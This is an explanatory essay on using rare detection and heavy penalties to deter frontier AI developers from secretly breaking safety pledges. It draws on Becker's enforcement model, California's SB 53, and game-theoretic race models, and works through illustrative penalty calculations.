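# Deterring hidden breaches of AI safety pledges with rare detection and heavy penalties

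## Safety pledges and the breaches outsiders cannot see

A safety pledge is a developer's promise to take, or refrain from, some action for safety. Developers make these promises to the public, governments and rivals. The most important AI safety pledges come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These companies publish frontier AI frameworks, documents that set out how they will assess and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or a developer losing control of its model.

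Many AI safety pledges concern work inside the company that outsiders do not observe. A hidden breach is a broken pledge that outsiders cannot see from the company's products or publications. In the economics of law enforcement, a simple remedy for offences that authorities rarely catch is to make the penalty very large. Whether this remedy suits AI developers depends first on what they have promised and how much of it outsiders can check.

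### What frontier developers pledge

Frontier AI frameworks began as voluntary documents. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the major US developers promised world leaders at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to maintain and follow their frameworks. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks how AI companies keep their promises. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google its Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks vary in rigour, but their basic unit is an if-then promise that the company will put some safeguard in place if a model reaches some dangerous capability.

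The most familiar pledge is to test a new model for dangerous capabilities before customers get it. Google, for instance, commits to evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which gives developers one way to comply with the EU AI Act, is more specific about testing. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), companies that sign the Code should normally bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, with a recommended minimum of twenty business days' access before release.

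Developers also pledge to limit and supervise their internal use of a model, which can start well before customers see it. They pledge to guard the model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some have pledged to pause. Anthropic's original policy had the strongest such pledge, to stop if the company could not put the required safeguard in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

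### What an outsider can observe

These pledges differ a great deal in how much of the promised conduct leaves a trace outside the company.

| Pledge | What an outsider can see | What only insiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, and a report with each release | Whether the document exists and when it appeared | Whether its contents are true |
| Test before release | The release date and the company's summary of results | Which tests staff ran, on which version, and how hard they tried |
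| Pause at a danger threshold | Whether new products keep coming out | Whether training continues, and whether a model has crossed the threshold |
| Secure the model weights | The stated security goal, and a theft if the thief reveals it | Who has access, and what the daily practice is |
| Limit internal use | Almost nothing | Which models staff run, on what work, under what supervision |

The alleged breaches known so far fall mostly in the middle column. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that clearly barred deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for its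 published predecessor. Google first pointed to the older model's safety evaluations, and later added that it had run further ones. The same month, OpenAI released a model that it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity, without the safeguards that critics thought its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous.

The companies dispute The Midas Project's view of all three cases, but even on the harshest reading none was a hidden breach. In each case the company had published or put on sale what prompted the complaint. Even without the published score, an outsider could have run MASK on xAI's model because it was on the market. Outsiders cannot run such tests on a model that a company has not released.

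### How a breach stays hidden

If a developer skips a safety test that the model would have passed, customers cannot tell, because the test would have changed only what the company knows, not the product. If the model would have failed, the danger may surface later, or only if a rare, malicious user brings it out.

Mandatory disclosure gives outsiders only limited help in spotting breaches. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to publish its own summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It must keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator could examine it later, but someone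 would first need a reason to investigate.

A diluted test is harder to catch than a skipped one because some testing did take place. The EU Code says evaluators need deep access to the model, documentation, time, staff and computing power, and a shortage of any of these can make a test miss dangerous capabilities. Staff can also give evaluators a version of the model whose guardrails hide what it can do. This can happen without bad intent. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure, but an outsider or a court would struggle to tell a reasonable close call from a convenient one.

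Undisclosed internal deployment leaves outsiders the least evidence. The definitions in SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, count a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party. A company that uses a new model solely for its own research therefore has not deployed it under the law and does not have to publish a report on it. The company must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this summary is confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. If the company leaves a model out of the summary, the public cannot notice, and the Office can notice only if someone else tells it.

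Accounts differ on how much checking the law provides for. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Gallagher thinks the law promises accountability but provides no mechanism for it. Gallagher seems closer to right about hidden breaches, because the disclosure provisions give the Office channels for receiving reports and a duty to review those about serious incidents, but no power to enter a company and inspect it.

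### Three routes to a penalty

A developer that breaks a pledge does not automatically owe anybody anything. A penalty needs some legal basis, and there are three main candidates.

Some statutes oblige a developer to follow its own framework, and SB 53 is the clearest example. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the words "comply with" turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Kodama and Chen write in their guide for lab staff that the commitments in the framework are legally binding and that a breach can bring a civil penalty (of up to $1 million per violation). The law counts a developer as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start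 of 2027, is broadly similar.

The weakness of this route is that the company writes its own rules. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls that document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose detailed commitments the law did not cover. A developer can also openly withdraw a pledge instead of secretly breaking it, by amending its framework and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days.

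General laws against deceiving the public offer another basis for enforcement. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the states have comparable laws, so no AI statute is necessary. These laws punish misleading statements rather than skipped tests, so an authority has to identify something the developer told the public and show that it was misleading. This is much easier when the developer made a firm claim ("we tested this model for X before release") than when it only stated its aims. SB 53 similarly bans materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer complies with its framework, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

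Developers could also bind each other by contract. Two rivals might each agree to run a certain test before release and to pay the other an agreed sum if they cheat. A contract needs no new legislation, and the parties can add terms that a statute lacks, including a right to inspect. Without that right, the wronged company knows roughly what the public knows about its rival. Courts also do not enforce every sum that two companies agree on.

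### A pledge with no penalty: the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on its models, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

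This is quite a sensible list of what to check. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", and that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The Accord has no legal backing. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of supervising compliance, sets no qualifications for auditors, and does not require anyone to publish an audit.

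Administration officials followed up by meeting the signatories in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the resulting deadlines: December 31, 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and January 31, 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. Outsiders may well learn whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn whether the auditor saw the model that mattered. The Accord imposes no penalty on a company that fails to hire an auditor or to show the auditor that model.

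A signatory might still be liable under other law. If it announced that it had passed an independent audit that never took place, for example, the rules on deception could apply. But the Accord does not require signatories to announce anything, and a company that stays quiet has made no false statement.

An earlier federal scheme was even more opaque. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that let the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers chose to take part (Newsday, 2026). The administration had not published the framework behind the order by September 9, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release. Without access to the framework, outsiders would find it hard to accuse a developer of breaking its terms.

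### A worked case, and the proposal

In an invented example, a developer pledges to run a safety test before it releases its next model. It secretly skips the test, gets to market sooner, and comes out $1 billion ahead. The $1 billion figure keeps the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate of any real company's gain.

The penalty is what the law or the agreement imposes on a developer for a proved breach. A penalty paid in money to a public body is a fine. The amount collected may differ from the amount on paper, for example because the developer cannot pay.

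The detection probability is the chance that somebody both discovers the breach and proves it. In the example it is 5%, so about one in twenty such breaches would be proven. That 5% could come from a 10% chance that the skipped test comes to light, followed by a 50% chance that the evidence holds up.

The imposition probability is the chance that the authority or court imposes the full penalty once someone has proved the breach. A regulator may settle for less, or decide that the full amount would do too much damage. The example initially sets this chance at 100%. It helps to separate the imposition probability from the chance of proof because different things affect them. Inspectors and informants can raise the chance of proof, but they cannot make a reluctant regulator ask for the full amount.

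The proposal is to set the penalty for a proven breach so high that a developer with a 95% chance of getting away with it would still, on average, lose by cheating. If that works, nobody has to watch the developer very closely, because the size of the penalty makes up for how rarely it is imposed.

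## How a rare but heavy penalty can deter

The idea that a larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance of detection is much older than AI. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". The economist Gary Becker built a formal model of the problem in 1968 in *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974). The case for deterring hidden breaches with rare but very large penalties applies that model.

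### The developer's calculation

Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders can have the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs. This fits a company fairly well. A frontier developer can have reason to breach a pledge secretly if it expects more profit from breaking it than from keeping it, even if the developer is not reckless or hostile to safety.

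Call the gain from the breach G. If nobody proves the breach, the developer keeps G. If somebody does, it keeps G but pays the penalty F. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − pF.

The developer therefore breaches if the gain G is greater than the expected penalty pF, so the break-even penalty is G/p. In the running example, that is $1 billion divided by 5%, or $20 billion. If a hundred developers cheat and five are caught, a $20 billion penalty leaves ninety-five with a gain of $1 billion each and five with a net loss of $19 billion each. The gains and losses both total $95 billion, so cheating gains nothing on average, and any penalty above $20 billion produces an average loss.

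| Chance that someone discovers and proves the breach | Break-even penalty for a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion |
| 50% | $2 billion |
| 20% | $5 billion |
| 5% | $20 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion |

F is the total cost to the developer of a proved breach. If the authority takes back the $1 billion gain, that counts towards the $20 billion, and the developer loses another $19 billion.

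The p in this calculation is also the developer's own estimate of its chance of getting caught. If its managers believe that chance is 2%, a $20 billion penalty will not stop them, even if the true chance is 5%. The penalty would need to be $50 billion.

### Why the largest fine looks cheapest

Becker wanted to know how much a government should spend on catching offenders, and how hard it should punish them. He adds up what society loses from crime:

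L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × F × O.

Here O is the number of offences, D is the harm from those offences minus what offenders gain, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is society's loss from punishment, where b is the loss for each dollar of punishment an offender bears. b is greater than one for prison, because the public pays for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses. It is about zero for a fine, because someone else receives what the offender pays.

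So a bigger fine costs society almost nothing, while a higher chance of detection, p, requires more inspectors, investigators and courts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator spends $200 million a year to catch 20% of hidden breaches and fines each offender $5 billion. It could instead spend $50 million to catch 5% and raise the fine to $20 billion. The expected penalty is $1 billion in both cases, so a developer that cares only about the average outcome behaves the same, and the public saves $150 million a year.

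The same reasoning applies below 5%. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) take it to its limit in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the field. As long as the fine is less than everything the offender owns, the authority can raise it, spend less on detection, and keep pF constant. The cheapest policy is therefore to catch offenders rarely and fine them their entire wealth. They note that many scholars have found this result unrealistic and looked for reasons to set the fine lower.

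Becker noticed that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined very harsh sentences with a low chance of capture, and suggested that pressure to limit police spending might explain this. But in his model, the best response to a more damaging offence is often to raise both the chance of detection and the penalty. Bentham's rule holds, he points out, when the authority can change only the punishment, but an authority that can also change the chance of detection may do best to raise both. For pledges meant to prevent a catastrophe, this is an argument for spending more on inspection even if the penalties are already heavy.

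Actual penalties are often far below what the formula requires. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US income tax in 1995, when the government audited 1.7% of individual returns and the usual civil penalty was 20% of the underpayment. Someone who underpaid by a dollar could expect to lose about two cents. At that audit rate, the break-even penalty would have been about $59 for each dollar unpaid. Polinsky and Shavell think authorities could raise fines in many fields, including corporate health and safety, where fines are often tiny compared with the company's assets.

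### Gain or harm as the basis

The break-even penalty depends only on what the developer gains. Economists who write about punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, usually start from the harm to other people. If a breach does harm H and the offender has to pay with probability p, the penalty should be H/p, so that the offender's expected payment equals the harm. Becker mentions this in a footnote as the intellectual justification for triple damages. Tripling is right if one offender in three has to pay. If the chance is 5%, the penalty should be twenty times the harm.

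A harm-based penalty leaves a developer with a reason to breach its pledge when its gain exceeds the average harm. Suppose that skipping the safety test does $200 million of harm on average and gains the developer $1 billion. The harm-based penalty is $4 billion, which gives an expected penalty of $200 million, so the developer skips the test and accepts the risk. Economists would usually consider this a good result, because the gain exceeds the harm by $800 million. The gain-based penalty of $20 billion, by contrast, is meant to stop the breach altogether.

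It is debatable whether a developer's gain should count as a benefit to society. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) objected to Becker on this point, asking what evidence there is that society values the satisfaction someone gets from arson or murder. Unlike arson, skipping a safety test may benefit customers by getting them a useful model sooner. But part of the $1 billion may be business taken from rivals that ran their own tests, and there is no reason to protect that part.

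The choice matters less than it seems for a breach that could lead to catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the untested model causes a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, and the harm-based penalty is $100 billion. Becker concludes that, if enforcement were free, penalties should be high enough to eliminate offences that always do more harm than good. A penalty a little above $20 billion is enough to do that here.

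The gain-based figure is the better starting point for such a breach. An authority can roughly estimate the gain from the company's revenue and the timing of its release. To estimate the harm, it would have to multiply a small, unknown probability by the size of an unprecedented loss. However, the authority may underestimate the gain. If the real gain were $1.5 billion, a $20 billion penalty would leave the developer with an average profit of $500 million from cheating. It therefore makes sense to treat G/p as a floor and set the penalty well above it.

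The law can also penalize either the dangerous act itself or only the harm, if it occurs. Polinsky and Shavell describe a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of harm. If the company is certain to be caught, the penalty can be $1 million for using the tank or $10 million if the tank ruptures. A company that cares only about the average penalty will see these as equal, but a company might be able to pay $1 million and not $10 million.

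The same reasoning favours penalising the skipped test. If the penalty applied only after a disaster, the developer would have a 99% chance of never paying, even if proof afterwards were certain. The break-even penalty would be $1 billion divided by 1%, or $100 billion, and it would have to be collected from a company that had just caused a $500 billion disaster. Polinsky and Shavell point out that harm can be easier to detect than the act that caused it. For example, police may catch a driver who crashes more easily than one who only speeds. This is a difficulty with hidden breaches. But a pledge to test a model is meant to prevent the disaster, and a penalty imposed only afterwards has to be enormous to help prevent it.

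### Risk and mistaken findings

So far the developer has been risk neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes. A risk-averse developer would rather lose $1 billion for certain than take a 5% chance of losing $20 billion.

A risk-averse developer is easier to deter. A standard way to model risk aversion is to assume that doubling its wealth is worth the same to the developer however rich it already is (mathematically, that it values the logarithm of its wealth). For a developer worth $25 billion, the break-even penalty in the running example then falls from $20 billion to about $14 billion. For one worth $100 billion, it falls to about $18 billion, because the penalty is a smaller share of its wealth. It is uncertain how far real companies behave this way. Shareholders with stakes in many companies can bear a disaster at one of them more easily than its managers can.

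Risk aversion also weakens the case for making the fine as large as possible. Polinsky and Shavell (1979) first proved, in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, that the best fine may be below the maximum when offenders dislike risk. Even a small chance of ruin harms those who bear it, so the fine does more than transfer money. If detection is cheap enough, society does better with a smaller fine and a higher p.

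However, this result applies to strict liability, where offenders pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were, and some have good reason to go ahead and risk the fine. The later survey by Polinsky and Shavell shows that the result changes when the law punishes only people who fall below a standard. People who meet the standard bear no risk, so a maximum fine doesn't hurt them. A safety pledge is a standard of this kind, so a developer that runs the promised test should owe nothing, whether the penalty is $20 million or $20 billion.

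But authorities make mistakes. A company and a court could easily disagree in good faith about a clause like xAI's honesty threshold, which xAI said did not cover coding models.

Suppose an honest developer has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly found in breach. With a $20 billion penalty, keeping the pledge then has an expected cost of $100 million. Such errors also weaken deterrence, because cheating raises the chance of paying by only 4.5 percentage points, from 0.5% to 5%. The break-even penalty therefore rises to about $22.2 billion. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because innocence then offers less protection. Very heavy penalties therefore need precisely worded pledges. "We will run this test on the final version before release" is a much safer basis for a $20 billion penalty than "we will evaluate our models appropriately".

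### Keeping the worse breach more expensive

Another reason not to set every penalty at the maximum is that offenders often choose between a smaller offence and a larger one. Stigler observes that if the law cuts off a thief's hand for stealing $5, the thief might as well steal $5,000. Penalties therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the offence to provide what he calls marginal deterrence.

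Suppose the developer can gain $1 billion by skipping the safety test, or $800 million by running a diluted version. Skipping is more dangerous, because even a diluted test may catch something. If the authority can collect at most $10 billion and the chance of detection, p, is 5%, the expected penalty is at most $500 million, which is too little to deter either breach.

If both breaches draw the full $10 billion penalty, diluting the test leaves the developer with $300 million on average and skipping it leaves $500 million, so the developer skips it. If the authority lowers the penalty for diluting to $4 billion, diluting leaves $600 million, so the developer dilutes the test instead, which is safer than skipping it. This works only if the gap between the two penalties exceeds the extra gain from the worse breach divided by p, the chance of detection. Here that threshold is $200 million divided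 by 5%, or $4 billion, and the gap is $6 billion.

The problem goes away if the authority can credibly threaten a penalty of more than $20 billion, since the developer would then commit neither breach. So marginal deterrence matters most when something keeps penalties below the break-even level. It also matters after a first breach, because a developer that already faces the maximum penalty for skipping a test faces no further penalty for lying to an auditor about it.

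Stigler notes that the chance of getting caught at least once rises with the number of offences, which gives a criminal reason to attempt a few very large ones. A developer that commits ten independent breaches, each with a 5% chance of being proved, has about a 40% chance of having at least one proved. If it reasoned like Stigler's criminal, it would keep its promises on small matters and cheat only on the test that was blocking a very profitable release. Stigler therefore argues that both the penalty and the chance of detection should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

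### A lower penalty for owning up

The authority can also offer a lower penalty to a developer that reports its own breach. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds this option to Becker's model. An offender can report itself and pay the lower penalty for certain, or stay silent and face the full penalty F with probability p. A risk-neutral offender reports itself if the lower penalty is no more than pF, which is $1 billion if F is $20 billion and p is 5%.

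Setting the reduced sum at exactly that level leaves deterrence unchanged, because a developer considering a breach expects to lose $1 billion whether or not it confesses. The authority saves money because it no longer has to investigate those who confess. Risk-averse developers also gain, because they pay a fixed sum instead of risking a much larger penalty, and far more companies could pay $1 billion than $20 billion. With a safety pledge, the authority also learns from a confession that a model is untested, perhaps while there is still time to test it.

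The discount for confessing has to be very large, 95% in this example. Offering to halve the penalty would achieve nothing, because no developer would pay $10 billion to escape an expected loss of $1 billion. But too large a discount would make breaches profitable. If confessing cost only $400 million, the developer could skip the test, release the model, confess, and keep $600 million.

The threat to developers who don't confess also has to stay credible, so inspectors must keep examining them at the promised rate even after most offenders have confessed. Inspectors may not be able to commit to that.

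Versions of this arrangement were already common when Kaplow and Shavell wrote. Under US law, companies could face fines or imprisonment just for failing to report a release of hazardous substances, and organisations that had not reported their offences faced harsher sentences under federal guidelines. A hit-and-run driver is in a similar position, because failing to report the accident is itself a crime.

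### From the stated penalty to the expected penalty

Becker's condition compares the gain with pF, as if every proved breach led to payment of the full penalty. In practice the authority may not impose it, the law may cap it, and the developer may not have the money. Putting these limits into the formula gives

expected penalty = p × r × the smallest of (stated penalty, legal cap, collectible assets).

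Here r is the probability that the penalty is imposed, the legal cap is the largest penalty the law allows, and collectible assets are what the authority can take from the developer. The developer breaches if its gain exceeds the whole expression.

In the running example, r is 100%. With a stated penalty of $20 billion, no lower cap and enough assets to pay, the expected penalty is $1 billion. If the authority would impose the full penalty only half the time, the expected penalty falls to $500 million and the break-even penalty doubles to $40 billion. If r stays at 100% but the law caps the penalty at $5 billion, the expected penalty is $250 million. Raising the stated penalty to $40 billion would not change that, because the developer would still pay at most $5 billion. If the cap applied and the authority also imposed the penalty only half the time, the developer would expect to lose $125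 million by cheating and would gain $1 billion.

A heavier penalty can also reduce the chance that it is imposed. Becker recognised that judges and juries may be less willing to convict when punishments are very severe, and Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders may work harder to avoid detection. Doubling the stated penalty can therefore produce much less than double the expected penalty, even when the developer could pay the full amount.

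When the penalty is limited, deterrence requires a minimum chance of detection. If the authority can collect no more than $5 billion, deterring a breach worth $1 billion to the developer requires at least a 20% chance that the developer will have to pay. If the authority can collect less than $1 billion, even certain detection will not deter the breach. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, so even with certain detection, a court would have to count the skipped test as a thousand separate violations to cancel the gain. With a 5% chance of detection, it would have to count twenty thousand.

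## What heavy penalties do to rivals deciding whether to pledge

The calculation so far starts with a developer that has already pledged. But most safety pledges are voluntary, and a developer worried about a $20 billion penalty can decline to pledge. The penalty therefore has to deter developers that would cheat while still leaving pledging worthwhile for those that intend to keep their word.

### Joining and complying

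Let V be what a developer gains by pledging and C what it costs to keep the pledge, both compared with not pledging at all. Let q be the chance that an honest developer wrongly has to pay the penalty. An honest developer that pledges ends up with V − C − qF, and one that does not pledge ends up with zero. Joining therefore pays if

V − C > qF.

Cheating brings the extra gain G, but it raises the chance of paying from q to p. Complying pays more than cheating if

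(p − q) × F > G.

A larger penalty F makes the second condition easier to meet and the first one harder.

In the running example, a 0.5% chance of wrongly paying $20 billion means pledging has to bring in at least $100 million more than the pledge costs to keep. The mistake might come from a careless auditor or a false report by an insider.

Suppose pledging is worth $800 million to the developer and keeping the pledge costs $600 million. Cheating secretly saves the developer that $600 million and gains it another $400 million, because its rivals believe it is testing and take time to run their own tests. The total gain from cheating is therefore the usual $1 billion. The developer's options compare as follows, with not pledging counted as zero.

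| Penalty | Pledge and comply | Pledge and cheat | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | +$150 million | +$700 million | Cheat |
| $20 billion | +$100 million | +$200 million | Cheat |
| $30 billion | +$50 million | −$300 million | Comply |
| $50 billion | −$50 million | −$1.3 billion | Do not pledge |

Only a penalty between about $22.2 billion and $40 billion gets the developer both to pledge and to comply. A lighter penalty makes the pledge most attractive to developers that plan to break it.

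This range is fragile. If the chance of a wrongful penalty were 1% instead of 0.5%, deterring cheats would take a penalty of at least $25 billion, but honest developers would refuse to pledge at anything above $20 billion, so no penalty would work. Better detection would solve the problem if it didn't produce more wrongful penalties. With p at 20% and q at 1%, any penalty between about $5.3 billion and $20 billion would work.

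Risk aversion narrows the range further. For a developer worth $25 billion that values money logarithmically, as described earlier, a 0.5% chance of losing $20 billion is as bad as a certain loss of about $200 million, which cancels everything it stood to gain by pledging.

The value of pledging, V, is hard to measure. Customers may trust a developer more if it pledges, or a government may give it contracts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), stresses recruitment. He writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them it was the reason. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but it describes a benefit that a developer could lose by refusing to pledge.

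### How the value of pledging depends on rivals

In a 2026 calculation known as the AI regulator's dilemma, the value of pledging, V, grows with the share of frontier AI capacity that the scheme covers and can credibly verify. The amounts are illustrative and could stand for billions of euros. Pledging is worth 0.80 at full coverage and 0.48 at the assumed coverage of 60%. Complying costs 0.20. Cheating saves that cost and brings in another 0.35, but hiding the breach costs 0.10. A developer that cheats has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, compared with 6% for an honest one.

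With these numbers, the penalty has to be between 1.02 and 4.67. The calculation sets it at 1.46, where an honest developer prefers complying to cheating and joining to staying out, each by 0.19. It then changes one input at a time by 50%.

| Change | Margin for complying over cheating | Margin for joining over staying out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Penalty halved | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| Chance of catching a cheat halved | −0.17 | 0.19 |
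| Coverage halved | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| Extra gain from cheating up 50% | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Cost of complying up 50% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Chance of a wrongful penalty up 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Changing the penalty can make up for a lower chance of catching cheats, but not for covering too few rivals. If the chance of catching a cheat falls by half, a penalty of about 2.4 restores deterrence and honest developers still join. If coverage falls by half, deterring cheats still takes a penalty of 1.02, but honest developers will accept at most 0.67.

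The assumed 50% chance of catching a cheat is also far more favourable than the 5% in the running example. If it were 5% and honest developers still had a 6% chance of being penalised, they would be at greater risk than cheats, and a heavier penalty would increase their disadvantage.

This calculation and the two evolutionary models that follow use numbers chosen to show how the incentives interact, rather than measurements from real companies.

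### When commitment spreads in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies how rivals influence each other using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Two developers race through about 100 rounds of work towards a large prize. A safe developer loses 1 unit of payoff each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids that loss and moves at speed 1.5, but a disaster may wipe out its winnings.

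Suppose the chance of disaster is 60%. The model's payoffs then give two safe developers an average of 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones about 31. When an unsafe developer races a safe one, the unsafe one earns about 61 and the safe one less than 1. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

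At this speed advantage, the conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers learn to be safe without intervention. Below it, they earn more as a group by taking the risk.

Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both make it. The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Commits? | Conduct |
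|---|---|---|
| Honest signatory | Yes | Safe if the rival also commits, otherwise unsafe |
| Punishing signatory | Yes | The same, and punishes a rival that commits and cheats |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | Always safe |

Punishment slows down a developer that breaks its pledge. In peer punishment, the wronged developer imposes it and loses some speed by doing so. In institutional punishment, an outside body such as the European Union imposes it, so neither racer loses speed by imposing it, and the model no longer includes signatories that punish. Neither version punishes developers that take risks openly.

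Under peer punishment, commitment spreads at risk levels in the lower part of the range where private and collective interests conflict. Punishing signatories take over there because they are safe with each other but just as unsafe as open risk-takers when they meet them. Open risk-takers therefore gain no advantage over them and miss the better results that signatories get together. Safe outsiders dominate at higher levels of risk, and open risk-takers dominate at low levels.

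Punishment works best when it slows the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. Fewer developers are unsafe when the punisher lowers its own speed by 0.3 to lower the cheat's by 1 than when both lose 1. Some cheats survive in the second case. Institutional punishment has similar effects, but they are weaker when the institution slows cheats by only half as much.

Han and colleagues also tried punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it had committed. This discouraged risk-taking even where the group gained from it, so they see the freedom to stay out as an advantage of voluntary commitments. That conclusion depends on their model's assumption that only the unsafe developer loses anything in a disaster, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. Such a risk is hard to defend for an AI model that might help someone release a pathogen, because most of the victims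 would have no share in the prize.

The model also assumes that developers can see cheating, and it leaves out wrongful penalties. A developer facing hidden breaches would seldom know whom to punish. If it could not tell cheats from honest signatories, its own commitment would leave it open to exploitation.

### How much detection the penalty needs

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, add imperfect detection to a similar race. They study regulatory markets, in which a government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire private regulators to check them. A regulator can pay for good detection tools, or save the money and catch nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how safe to be.

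In the main setting, a regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. The prize is worth 100 per round of the race, and the government offers each regulator 1.2 for every company it oversees, slightly more than the extra cost of good tools, which is 1. With these values, a detection rate of about 0.6 brings companies' choices closest to what is best for society. At lower rates, companies still take some risks that are bad for society, and much higher rates also deter some risks that society would accept.

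The 0.6 figure applies to that setting and is not a target for real inspectors. Bova and colleagues note that a lower detection rate requires a stronger punishment, as in Becker's model. The strongest punishment they consider is barring the company from AI development altogether. They think this is implausible in most cases because established companies are very difficult to remove from their markets. Their example is Microsoft, which stayed in its markets despite legal action over anti-competitive behaviour. If the worst realistic punishment is a delay, deterrence requires a much higher detection rate, and the 5% in the running example looks very low.

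In the model, the concern about too much regulation also fades once AI can do enough harm to people outside the industry, which makes higher detection rates easier to justify. This seems the more relevant version of the model for pledges about catastrophic risks.

How the government pays regulators also matters. In the model, paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught fails because companies behave safely when they see a regulator with good tools, so the regulator earns no bounties. It then stops paying for the tools, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and taking the money back if they miss an unsafe company. The government then needs its own way to find the companies they missed, which is hard if the breaches are hidden.

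Voluntary pledges could be part of such a market. Bova and colleagues suggest that private regulators could enforce them alongside the government's targets, and that better detection would make the pledges more credible. Better detection could therefore raise V as well as p, because customers and rivals value a pledge more if they believe somebody checks it.

### Escaping the penalty without cheating

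In the race model, developers who openly take risks avoid punishment by never pledging. A real developer can also pledge so vaguely that nobody can prove a breach, or change the pledge before it becomes hard to keep.

Honest and dishonest developers would both ask for wording loose enough to allow almost any conduct, because it protects them from penalties. Suppose a promise to run a specific test becomes a promise to "evaluate models appropriately", and this cuts the chance of catching a cheat (p) from 5% to 1% and the chance of wrongly penalizing an honest developer (q) from 0.5% to 0.1%. With a $30 billion penalty, an honest developer's expected cost from wrongful findings falls from $150 million to $30 million. A cheat's expected penalty falls from $1.5 billion to $300 million, far less than the $1 billion it gains by cheating. Both would gain even more from the looser wording if the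 penalty were heavier.

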